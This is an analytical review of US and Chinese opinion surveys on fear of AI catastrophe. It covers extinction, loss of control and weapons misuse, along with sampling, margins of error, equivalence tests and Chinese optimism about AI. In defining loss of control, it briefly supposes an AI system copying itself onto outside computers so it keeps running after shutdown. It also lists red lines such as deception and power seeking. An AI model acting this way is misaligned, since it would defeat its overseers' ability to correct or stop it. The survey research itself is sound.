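# Survey evidence on fear of AI catastrophe in the United States and China

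## Who has been asked, and about which dangers

Since 2023, pollsters have asked more and more often whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe by wiping out humanity, escaping human control, or helping people make and use weapons. They ask Americans these questions every few months but ask people in China far less often, although companies in these two countries build the most capable systems.

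The comparison matters because some scientists want the United States and China to agree in advance on a danger point at which both would stop. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* describes one version, in which a system that crosses a "red line" must be shut down immediately, along with every copy. Chinese and Western experts at another meeting, in Beijing, agreed on five such lines, according to Zhou, Ng and Tse's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024): autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapon development, cyberattacks, and deception.

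Proposals like these often assume that both sides fear the same thing. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in an interview for Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* that all countries want to prevent AI from taking over, so any country that found a way would gladly share it. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, collects similar statements by Chinese leaders, including President Xi Jinping's call in 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control". Such statements show what a government is willing to announce, but they are weak evidence of what the public or researchers in Chinese laboratories fear. A government that had to defend a costly halt at home would presumably want the support of both groups. Two countries with different fears might still sign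 an agreement, but they would probably want different limits.

### The three dangers

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that AI kills all humans. Some surveys add "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures where people survive but no longer have any say. The polling company YouGov used the narrower definition in 2023, when it asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Unlike extinction, losing a job to AI is something people can recover from. For example, a translator who loses her clients can retrain or vote for a government that promises help.

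Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself onto outside computers and keep running there after its operators switch off the original. Privacy problems are more tractable, because a court can order the managers of a company that misuses medical records to stop.

Weapons misuse means people using AI to make weapons or carry out attacks, for example by engineering a virus. The AI may work exactly as its user wishes. Using a chatbot to spread a false story is also misuse, but other people can publish a correction, whereas nobody can recall a virus. Some surveys ask about the related concern of military AI rather than about criminals or terrorists. Autonomous weapons, for example, select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack.

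Answers about one danger are not reliable evidence of what people think about another. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans in an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News thought extinction was likely, while 63% of respondents in the same survey thought loss of control was likely. Questions about AI in general are even harder to interpret. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) draws on a survey in 33 markets that asked how serious a problem "the dangers of artificial intelligence" are, and respondents could have been thinking of layoffs, fraud or the end of the world.

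Everyday worries are also much more common than fear of catastrophe, at least in America. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 84% worry about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about its effect on privacy, and 41% that some technology will end the human race. Of the Americans YouGov (2026) polled in the spring, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs available. A headline about "concern over AI" may therefore have little to do with catastrophe.

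### Publics, experts and how a poll works

Some surveys cover the public, which may mean all adults, adult citizens or registered voters, and the choice of group can matter a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used the same 2023 statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of 1,001 US voters surveyed in July 2023, 70% agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The dates and settings also differed, so the gap may have other causes, but it is a good reason not to treat students as representative of a nation.

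The other group surveyed is AI experts. No register of them exists, so researchers have to choose a definition. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading conferences such as NeurIPS, and thousands have replied. The definition can skew the results. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried.

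Expert surveys usually ask for a probability, and the summary figure depends on whether it is a mean or a median. Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The mean is 20%, while the median, the middle answer, is 5%. The 82% answer raises the mean, but the median would be the same if that answer were 10%.

For surveys of the public, the main issue is how people get into the sample. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) comes close to this, because its 5,119 respondents belong to a standing panel that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random. An opt-in online panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, from which a pollster fills quotas, such as a set number of women or of people over 60. YouGov's American panel is opt-in,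 so many of the American figures on catastrophe come from volunteers.

Neither method yields a sample that perfectly represents the country, so pollsters weight the answers. If women are half of all adults but 40% of respondents, each woman's answer counts 1.25 times and each man's about 0.83 times. CBS News (2026) weighted a May poll of 2,064 adults by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote.

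The margin of error describes how far chance alone is likely to push a result from the true figure, by convention in 95 samples out of 100. For a share near one half it is roughly

1.96 × √(0.25 × *d* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of respondents and *d*, the design effect, is the price in precision that weighting exacts. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a probability-based panel of 1,330 US adults with a design effect of 1.68, which gives ±3.5 percentage points. Without the design effect the margin would be ±2.7. Small groups fare much worse. The same sample has only 115 political independents, and at the same design effect their margin is about 12 points.

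The margin-of-error formula assumes a random sample. For an opt-in panel, it accounts for chance variation in who is sampled from the panel, but not for the absence of people who would never join one. YouGov's 20,810 respondents in 2023 give a calculated margin below one point. Sampling more people from the panel would not make up for the kinds of people missing from it. Some of the best American samples come from surveys that did not ask about catastrophe, such as Annenberg's, which asked about jobs, data centers and regulation.

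### The surveys

The table lists surveys from 2023 to the summer of 2026, including some not yet introduced. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave Americans a list of likely causes of extinction. The sample and dates for the Yahoo News poll come from Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025). *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll for the magazine The Argument.

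The main national source for China is the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which published *Chinese Outlook on International Security* in 2024 and 2025. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. Zhang (2026), in *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, ran an experiment on Chinese adults.

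| Survey | Year | Country | Population | Sample size | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | United States | Adults | 20,810 | Extinction |
| AI Policy Institute, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 2023 | United States | Voters | 1,001 | Extinction |
| YouGov | 2025 | United States | Adult citizens | 1,128 | Extinction, by likely cause |
| Yahoo News, in Android Central | 2025 | United States | Adults | 1,770 | Extinction; loss of control |
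| The Argument, in Jain | 2026 | United States | Registered voters | 3,008 | Extinction |
| GlobeScan | 2025 | 33 markets, including both countries | General public | 31,960 in all | None by name |
| The Paper, in Zhou and colleagues | 2024 | China | Mostly people under 35 | Not in their account | Loss of control |
| CISS | 2024 | China | Mainland adults | 2,662 | Military use of AI |
| Corvino and Li | 2024 | China | Students at two universities | 1,028 | Risks of AI overall |
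| CISS | 2025 | China | Mainland adults | 2,000 | Loss of control; weapons |
| Zhang | 2026 | China | Adults from an online panel | 635 | Fear of AI in general |
| AI Impacts, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | 2023 | International | Conference authors | Thousands | Catastrophic outcomes |

Several American polls followed in September 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covers a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers another on harm to people. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* repeats a question YouGov has asked since 2023, so answers can be compared over time. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers both a threat to human survival and people using AI to harm others, a danger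 close to weapons misuse.

The imbalance extends beyond questions about catastrophe. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that 28.3% covered the United States and 8.4% covered China. Almost none of the studies, in any country, dealt with artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical human-level AI in many catastrophe scenarios. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019) published an early survey of Americans and announced plans to poll people in China too. When Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field for the same center in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, they still drew mainly on research from North America and Europe and warned against applying their findings elsewhere.

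### Has any Chinese poll been representative?

Zhou and colleagues at Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote in a May 2024 report that no Chinese poll had a fully representative sample. Polls on the safety of the most advanced systems, they wrote, were "not at all representative". They had found only one new relevant poll in six months, by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet. More than two-thirds of the poll's respondents were under 35, and it was unclear what the pollsters had meant by "loss of control". Zhou and colleagues wrote that the Chinese public seemed to think both that AI could cause extinction and that the risks were controllable, but they asked readers to treat both statements with caution.

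Concordia AI has since updated the report, announcing a 2026 edition in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, in July. Whether the 2024 verdict still holds depends on what pollsters have done since then.

The 2025 CISS survey is the strongest challenge to Concordia's verdict. CISS surveyed 2,000 mainland adults online in July and September 2025, with quotas for gender, age, region and urban or rural residence based on the national census. Its list of 17 possible threats included "uncontrolled" general and super artificial intelligence, and the use of AI in the nuclear, chemical and biological fields. The sample is much more representative than The Paper's readers, so "not at all representative" is too harsh for the best Chinese evidence available today. But it includes only people who are online, and traits without quotas can still be skewed. In the 2024 round, about three-quarters of the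 sample held a bachelor's or vocational college degree. Judging by these survey designs, I think Concordia is still right that no Chinese poll is fully representative.

 The GlobeScan survey does not change this. GlobeScan describes its online samples as representative, but its question names none of the three dangers.

Zhang's April 2026 experiment randomly assigned 635 members of an online panel to 12 conditions, about 53 people in each, to test how the source of a message about AI risk affects trust and fear. Random assignment can reveal such effects even in an unrepresentative sample, but the results cannot show how many people in China are afraid.

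The CISS series has limits in its questions as well as its sample. In 2025 the center asked how threatening each challenge was to China, whereas the American questions concern the human race. Between 2024 and 2025 it also replaced its items on military and civilian AI with the two on uncontrolled AI and on nuclear, chemical and biological uses, so even the best Chinese source has only one year of data on each of those two dangers.

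## What it would mean for two countries to fear AI equally

Even a perfect poll in each country would not settle whether Americans and Chinese people are equally afraid of AI, because "fear" can mean several things. One person may think a catastrophe is unlikely and still worry about it often, while another puts the chance at one in three and rarely thinks about it. To test whether people in two countries fear AI equally, researchers must specify which kind of fear they are comparing, how they measure it, and how large a difference still counts as equal.

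### Five measures of fear

A survey can measure how likely people think a bad outcome is, how bad they think it would be, how much they worry about it from day to day, how high they rank it among other dangers, and what they would give up to avoid it.

Pollsters mostly ask about beliefs, such as how probable an outcome is. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of 189 opinion studies and found that 88% of the questions concerned what people know or believe about AI, 7% concerned behavior, and 4% concerned feelings. Probabilities are useful because they are numbers, but the question must specify a time period, since a 5% chance of extinction by 2030 is far more alarming than a 5% chance over the next thousand years.

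The severity of extinction may seem beyond dispute, but the severity of loss of control is much less clear, since the phrase could cover anything from a brief failure of the payment system to permanent rule by machines. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 international experts rated 24 risks over several rounds, and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. The severity scale ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Both more than a million deaths and financial losses above $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so two experts could have given a risk the same rating while one pictured a plague and the other a market crash.

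People can believe that AI is dangerous and still worry little about it. Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* reports on a survey of about 5,600 American adults conducted between February and April 2025. When asked how much they worried about AI's effects, 37% said "only a little bit" and 19% said "not at all". But the half of the sample who also rated statements about AI tended to agree that it poses significant danger, with an average rating of 1.2 on a scale from −3 to +3.

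How high people rank AI among their concerns depends on what else worries them. In the poll for The Argument, Jain reports, 27% of American voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction possible without ranking AI as important. During a recession, people might rank AI lower without fearing it any less.

Experts' rankings can also differ from their severity ratings. In Saeri and colleagues' study, overreliance on AI ranked eighth among experts' top concerns but 20th by severity. Part of the gap may come from differences in who answered, since experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

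The most demanding measure of fear is how much people would give up to reduce the risk, and economists have a standard way to put a price on that. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, so avoiding a 1% risk of death should be worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of US output per head. The figure is based on a value officials use, and people asked directly might offer much less. A comparison between countries would also need to use shares of income, because the same sum is a larger sacrifice in a poorer country.

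The table shows how two invented countries, Northland and Southland, could match on some of these measures and differ on others.

| Measure | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an AI catastrophe this century | 5% | 5% |
| Share who say it would be among the worst events in history | 90% | 90% |
| Share who worry about it every week | 40% | 15% |
| Share who rank it among the country's top three problems | 6% | 20% |
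| Median share of one year's income people would give up to prevent it | 1% | 3% |

A pollster who asked only about probability would report that the countries were equally afraid. One who asked about weekly worry would find Northland far more afraid, and one who asked about money would find the opposite. Perhaps Northland's news programs cover AI every night, but few people there trust the government to spend the money well. All three pollsters would be correct, provided each named the measure.

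### The same median, a different tail

Two countries can also have the same median on a measure and still differ. Suppose 100 people in each of two invented countries, Northland and Southland, estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. In both, 40 people say 1% and 20 say 5%. In Northland, 35 of the other 40 say 10% and 5 say 50%. In Southland, 10 say 10% and 30 say 50%. The median is 5% in both countries, but Southland has six times as many people above 25%. The means, 7.4% and 17.4%, partly reflect this difference.

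The most fearful people may matter more than the median person, since those who march, donate or refuse to work on a technology presumably come mostly from that group. A comparison of medians should therefore include the share of people in each country who put the chance of catastrophe above some threshold, such as 25%.

An average can also hide how likely each person thinks the worst outcomes are. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, AI race dynamics and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5. But the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, assuming no new safeguards, at 16.6% for race dynamics and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The uncertainty ranges overlap a good deal, so the gap could be due to chance.

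### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Suppose a pollster asks 500 randomly chosen people in each of two countries whether they worry about losing control of AI, and 17% of one sample and 20% of the other say yes. The difference is 3 percentage points. Its standard error, which describes how much the difference would typically vary from one pair of samples to the next, is

√(0.17 × 0.83 / 500 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 500) ≈ 0.0245

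or about 2.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, from about −2 to 8 points. Because the interval includes zero, a statistician would say that the difference is not significant. A journalist might then write that the two countries are equally worried. But the interval also includes a gap of 7 points, which would mean that the more worried country had about 40% more worried people than the other.

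Doctors have made the same mistake with treatments. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference they were looking for. When it found no significant difference, they concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

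An ordinary significance test assumes that the two countries are the same and looks for evidence against that. An equivalence test, which Lakens (2017) explains for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*, assumes that they differ by at least some margin and looks for evidence that the difference is smaller. The researcher should choose the margin before seeing the data.

With a margin of 5 points, the pollster must rule out a gap that large in either direction. If worry were really 5 points lower in the country where 20% said yes, a poll would show it 3 points higher less than once in 1,000 tries, so the pollster can rule that out. But if worry there were really 5 points higher, a poll would show a gap of 3 points or less about one time in five. By convention, researchers rule out a possibility only if it would produce such a result at most one time in 20, so the poll does not show that the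 two countries' levels of worry are within 5 points of each other.

A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% interval for the difference fits entirely between −5 and 5 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each half of the test allows a 5% chance of error. In this example it runs from about −1 to 7, so the poll has too little data to show either a difference or equality.

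With larger samples, the two countries could differ significantly and still be equal within 5 points. With 3,000 people in each country and the same percentages, the 90% interval for the gap would run from about 1.4 to 4.6 points, which fits inside the margin. The 95% interval would run from about 1 to 5 points, which excludes zero. These results would be compatible because the gap is probably real and probably smaller than the margin.

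Choosing the margin is the hard part. When a researcher has no theoretical or practical reason to prefer one, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference that the sample is large enough to detect reliably. That is reasonable for a laboratory experiment, but in a comparison of countries it would let pollsters with small samples call two countries equal despite a large gap. A better margin would be the smallest gap that could change how the two governments bargain. There is no obvious number for this, so a pollster should probably report results for several margins. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend a three-sided version of the test, which can also show that one group exceeds the other by more than the margin.

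Differences between survey questions are a bigger obstacle to comparing the United States and China than sample size. If one person in five truly worried in both countries, about 1,100 respondents from each would give an 80% chance of showing that the two rates are within 5 points of each other. Showing that they are within 2 points would take about 6,900 from each. Weighting raises the required sample sizes, and the calculation, like the margin of error, assumes random samples. Even so, the Tsinghua center's 2025 survey and The Argument's poll were both probably large enough for a 5-point margin, but no equivalence test could compare their results because they asked different questions.

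### From matching polls to a shared fear

Suppose that pollsters did ask the same question in both countries, and that the answers passed an equivalence test. Someone who wanted to conclude that the two countries share a fear on which their governments might act would still need four premises:

1. People's answers report what they believe.
2. The questions mean the same thing in both countries.
3. Countries that match on one measure of fear match in fear.
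4. What the public and experts fear affects what governments do.

People might make up survey answers on the spot instead of reporting beliefs they already hold. Meier and Song (2025) tested this in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* by changing the order of questions about risk for 1,352 participants. When questions about probability came first, ratings of severity and feeling moved toward the answers people had just given. Ratings of probability stayed about the same in either order. This suggests that many people have no fixed view of how bad a danger is, and that a pollster could make two countries' answers match or differ by reordering the questions.

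People may also hide what they believe, which is a particular concern in China. If dishonesty or confusion shifted the answers equally in both countries, the percentages would be wrong but the comparison would still be valid. The comparison is misleading when answers are distorted more in one country. For example, if 30% of people in each country were afraid but a third of them in one country denied it, a poll would show 30% and 20%.

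The second premise requires measurement equivalence, which means that a question measures the same thing in the same way in two populations. Translation can break this equivalence. If the question works, the comparison can still mislead when the two samples miss different kinds of people. Vague words are a problem even within one language. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) describes a survey of 23 intelligence officers, who attached different numbers to the probability phrases they used in their own reports. If Americans called anything above a 30% chance "likely" and Chinese respondents used the word only for chances above 60%, equal shares answering "likely" would conceal a large difference in belief.

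Numerical answers avoid that problem, but they can still depend on how the question is worded. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, researchers in 2023 were randomly given one of three similar questions about extinction, and the median answer was either 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

Evidence on the third premise is mixed. *Risk perceptions of COVID-19 in Beijing* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) analyzed answers from 54,415 people, mostly Beijing residents, in early 2023. Worry and the perceived chance of infection were largely separate, and people who thought their own infection more probable worried very slightly less. The sample came from clinics, and 84% had already caught the virus, which may have made it less frightening. People can't become less afraid of extinction by living through it, so the result may not carry over to AI.

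For AI itself, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that, among 1,100 members of the public, how likely an AI development seemed was not significantly associated with how risky it seemed. As with the two-country poll, a non-significant result does not show that there is no link.

*An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception* reports that severity, likelihood of injury and worry moved together when 973 participants rated 54 consumer products. If fear of AI worked the same way, a match between two countries on one measure would be good evidence of a match on the others. But the analysis averaged over participants, so it shows that products people consider dangerous also worry them, not that the people who expect the most injuries worry the most. It also doesn't compare countries, so it can't show that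 two countries that match on one measure match on the others. Until someone measures several kinds of fear in both the United States and China, the safest conclusion from similar probability estimates is only that the two publics consider an AI catastrophe about equally likely.

Even if pollsters measured fear perfectly, it might not lead to government action. A fear that moves few votes puts little pressure on politicians, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) suggests that fear of extinction moves few. In message tests with 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective at mobilizing people in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children were the most effective. Dreksler and colleagues also warn that opposition to a use of AI is weak evidence of whether a person will act on it politically. People who fear AI equally may also disagree about whether to regulate it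 or to build it faster than a rival.

In China, where leaders do not face competitive national elections, public fear would have to influence them in other ways, such as through concern about unrest. Scientists who advise officials may have more influence than the public, which is one reason to survey experts separately. If neither group had much influence, equal levels of fear in surveys of two countries would be a poor guide to whether either government would agree to stop at a danger point.

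## Chinese optimism about AI in general

People in China are much more likely than Americans to trust AI, to welcome it and to expect more good than harm from it. Several organizations have found this with different questions, which makes it the best-supported finding in the comparison. It is less clear how much this reveals about fear of catastrophe, because the questions concern products, work and trust. Pollsters have asked few questions about catastrophe in both countries.

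### How big the gap is

The most quoted figures come from the AI Monitor, a yearly survey that the polling company Ipsos has run since 2022. Respondents say, among other things, whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review, uses the 2025 round, for which Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between March 21 and April 4. According to the magazine Asterisk, more than 85% of Chinese respondents agreed with the statement, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans. The Chinese share had risen 9 points since 2022. Ipsos supplied China's 2025 data separately and may not have published them in its own report, which makes the figure harder to check. Its Chinese sample also probably leans toward educated people in cities.

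Ipsos has since run a fifth round, in 32 countries. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that attitudes moved suddenly around the launch of ChatGPT and have shifted little since. The 2025 figures are therefore probably still close to current, although stable attitudes worldwide can hide changes in one country.

The communications company Edelman found an even wider gap. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) covers its online survey of about 1,000 people in each of five countries in October 2025. Respondents rated their trust in AI on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as trust. By that measure, 87% of Chinese respondents and 32% of Americans trusted AI. If the samples were random, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 51 to 59 points. The survey couldn't reach the 8% of Chinese people who are offline, but even if all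 of them distrusted AI, the Chinese figure would still be about 80%.

The Chinese figure varies between surveys. It was 78% in November 2023 and 72% in Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), while the American figure stayed between 30% and 32%. Opinion in China may have shifted, or Edelman's panel may have changed. In each of these surveys, though, the gap between the countries was at least 40 points.

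Edelman reports that 49% of Americans "reject" the growing use of AI, but that figure combines respondents who chose "resistant" with those who chose "hesitant". The other options were "comfortable", "enthusiastic" and "passionate".

The third and largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Separate translators put the questions into each language and back into English to check the meaning. The study's summary for China (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) reports that 68% of respondents there were willing to trust AI and 92% accepted or approved of it. Only 10% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 32% across all 47 countries.

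The table shows the main comparisons. The last row is based on Asterisk's account of a 2025 workplace study by KPMG and an Australian university.

| What respondents said | Source | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Ipsos, in Stanford HAI | Over 85% | Under 45% |
| I trust AI | Edelman | 87% | 32% |
| I am enthusiastic or passionate about its growing use | Edelman | 54% | 17% |
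| I am resistant or hesitant about its growing use | Edelman | 10% | 49% |
| Generative AI will improve most people's work lives, not harm them | Edelman | 71% | 40% |
| Generative AI will lift people out of poverty, not push more into it | Edelman | 73% | 33% |
| People like me will fall behind instead of gaining from generative AI | Edelman | 26% | 54% |
| I am willing to trust AI at work | KPMG, in Asterisk | 73% | 52% |

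Smaller studies show similar optimism. In Corvino and Li's study, about 80% of students at two elite Beijing universities expected AI to do more good than harm.

### Xinhua's lower figure

In September 2026 China's state news agency, Xinhua, published a noticeably lower figure. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cites "a recent survey" in which 69% of Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Xinhua does not name the pollster or give the sample or question wording, so the survey remains unidentified. The Melbourne study also reports 69% for China, but as the share who consider current safeguards sufficient, so the match is probably a coincidence.

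The difference from 85% may reflect how the questions were asked rather than a fall in optimism. Ipsos respondents agree or disagree with a statement, whereas Gillespie and colleagues also count people who think benefits and risks are balanced. Across their 47 countries, 42% said the benefits were greater, 32% said the risks were, and 26% said they were balanced. If 10% of Chinese respondents thought the risks were greater and 20% thought they were balanced, about 70% would remain optimistic, so a question of that kind could produce Xinhua's figure in the same population that gave Ipsos 85%. "Risks" may also bring worse things to mind than "drawbacks".

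### Americans have become more negative

American opinion is easier to follow than Chinese opinion because several US pollsters recruit respondents at random. Roser (2026) compared five such surveys in *More Americans are negative than positive about AI*, written for the website Our World in Data in November 2026. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively.

The longest trend comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021, about twice as many Americans were mainly concerned as mainly excited. By June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults, 52% were mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited, a ratio of more than five to one. Pew changed its description of AI slightly between the two surveys, but this is unlikely to account for such a large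 shift.

However, the measured level of optimism depends on how the question is worded. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% chose. Gallup, which surveyed 3,270 adults in May 2026, also found only 9% with a positive view. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 34% expected more good than harm and 55% expected more harm. Comparing Pew's 9% for the United States with Ipsos's 85% for China would therefore exaggerate the gap between the countries, because the two pollsters asked different questions.

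Edelman found no similar fall in the United States, where trust in AI was 30% in late 2023 and 32% two years later, a difference small enough to be chance. Americans seem to have become more worried about a technology that most of them already did not trust.

### What the larger international surveys add

Some well-known international surveys are of little help on China. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026, but *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) notes that China was not one of them. The headline is about what foreigners think of Chinese AI models, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding about Chinese opinion.

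Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries in 2025, probably not including mainland China. Stanford HAI reports that respondents tended to trust their own country most to regulate AI, and that trust in China was consistently the lowest, which would be surprising if Pew had polled Chinese people about their own government.

*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of 37 countries. In 34 of them, more adults felt positive than negative about AI, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). The headline results do not list mainland China among the 37, so they cannot confirm the Chinese figures. But they suggest that Chinese optimism is less unusual than American pessimism, since Gallup found high levels of worry in Western countries and optimism almost everywhere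 else.

### Why are people in China more optimistic?

Many writers have offered explanations for Chinese optimism about AI. Most are plausible, but only a few make predictions that existing surveys can test.

Memory of rapid growth may help explain Chinese optimism about AI. As Asterisk points out, China had no high-speed rail in 2003 and about 50,000 kilometers of it in 2025, and it went from cash to mobile payments largely without credit cards in between. People who watched that happen might well expect the next technology to help them too. If personal memory were the main cause, trust in AI should differ between those who remember a poor country and those who do not. It hardly differs in Edelman's survey, where 88% of Chinese adults under 35 trust AI, as do 86% of those over 54. In the United States, trust falls from 40% to 23% between the same age groups. This is a rough test, because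 younger Chinese adults also grew up during fast growth and may have learned about the earlier growth from their parents or at school.

Nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country Ipsos surveyed, even though India's economy was growing quickly. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) links excitement about AI to economic outlook, so people's expectations for the economy may matter more than their memories of past growth.

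In Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, Gillespie suggests that people in emerging economies trust AI more because they gain more from it. In those economies as a whole, and in China specifically, 82% of people report benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced economies. Edelman found that 60% of employees in China use AI at least weekly, compared with 37% in the United States. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) similarly describes how deeply AI has entered Chinese life, starting in childhood.

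People who have benefited from AI tend to trust it more. In the other four countries Edelman surveyed, trust in AI was 36 to 45 points higher among people who said generative AI had helped them understand complex ideas than among those who had noticed no effect. But people who already like AI presumably use it more and notice more benefits, so the causation could run in either direction. In the Melbourne study, 51% of Chinese respondents had experienced or observed harm from AI, compared with about 40% worldwide. If experience alone shaped opinion, those harms should have reduced Chinese optimism more than they apparently have.

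In Gillespie and colleagues' model of trust in AI across 47 countries, confidence in institutions and the belief that existing laws are adequate had the strongest influence. China fits this pattern, since 69% of respondents there consider the safeguards sufficient, compared with 43% worldwide. The United States does too, since only 31% of respondents there trust the government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in Ipsos's 2025 survey.

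Edelman asked people in four countries whether they trusted government leaders and regulators to tell the truth about generative AI, but did not ask this in China. Stanford HAI's comparison of trust in government regulation also has no Chinese figure.

The answers Edelman did collect suggest that Chinese trust in AI may be part of a broader tendency to express trust. Between 80% and 88% of Chinese respondents trusted each of eleven other groups, from friends and family to chief executives. Online influencers scored 84%, the same as technology journalists. Among Americans, trust in the same groups ranged from 27% to 71%. Either people in China are very trusting in general or they tend to give trusting answers in surveys, so a high score for AI is less remarkable than it looks. Knowledge of the rules does not explain the confidence in safeguards either. Only 49% of respondents in the Melbourne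 study knew of any AI regulations or policies in China, so at least a fifth must have judged the safeguards sufficient without knowing of any rules.

**Media tone.** Chinese state media promote AI heavily. Asterisk reports that in January 2026 they remade a 1999 pop song that mentioned Windows 98 into one about robots. Edelman's survey provides only weak evidence that media coverage explains Chinese optimism, though people are poor judges of what has influenced them. In the survey, 62% of Chinese respondents and 38% of Americans said that seeing fewer media stories about AI "nightmare scenarios" would make them more enthusiastic about AI. But Chinese respondents were more likely than Americans to agree with each of the 13 suggestions on Edelman's list, and the one about the media came last in both countries. A better test would track what people in each country read about AI and whether their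 opinions then changed.

**Job prospects of the young.** Wei Wei, a former correspondent for Chinese state television, argues in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (2026) that young people in the two countries have different economic outlooks. Wei cites a Harvard poll in which 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI threatened their job prospects. In a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people, the share worried about AI displacing jobs fell from 60.5% to 39.4% in 2025. The Chinese survey was not limited to young people, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

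Job prospects in China are not obviously good. Youth unemployment is close to 17%, according to Asterisk, which also reports that 49% of Chinese respondents in one survey believed AI would replace jobs. Income does not explain the gap between the countries either. Among the poorest quarter of Edelman's Chinese respondents, 36% expected people like them to fall behind because of generative AI, compared with 47% of the richest quarter of Americans. Richer people were less worried in both countries, by 15 points in China and 18 in the United States, but Americans were at least 25 points more worried at every income level. Job prospects could still matter through what people expect of their employers. Given a choice between two statements, 61% of Chinese respondents thought business leaders were honest with their employees about job cuts, compared with 30% of Americans.

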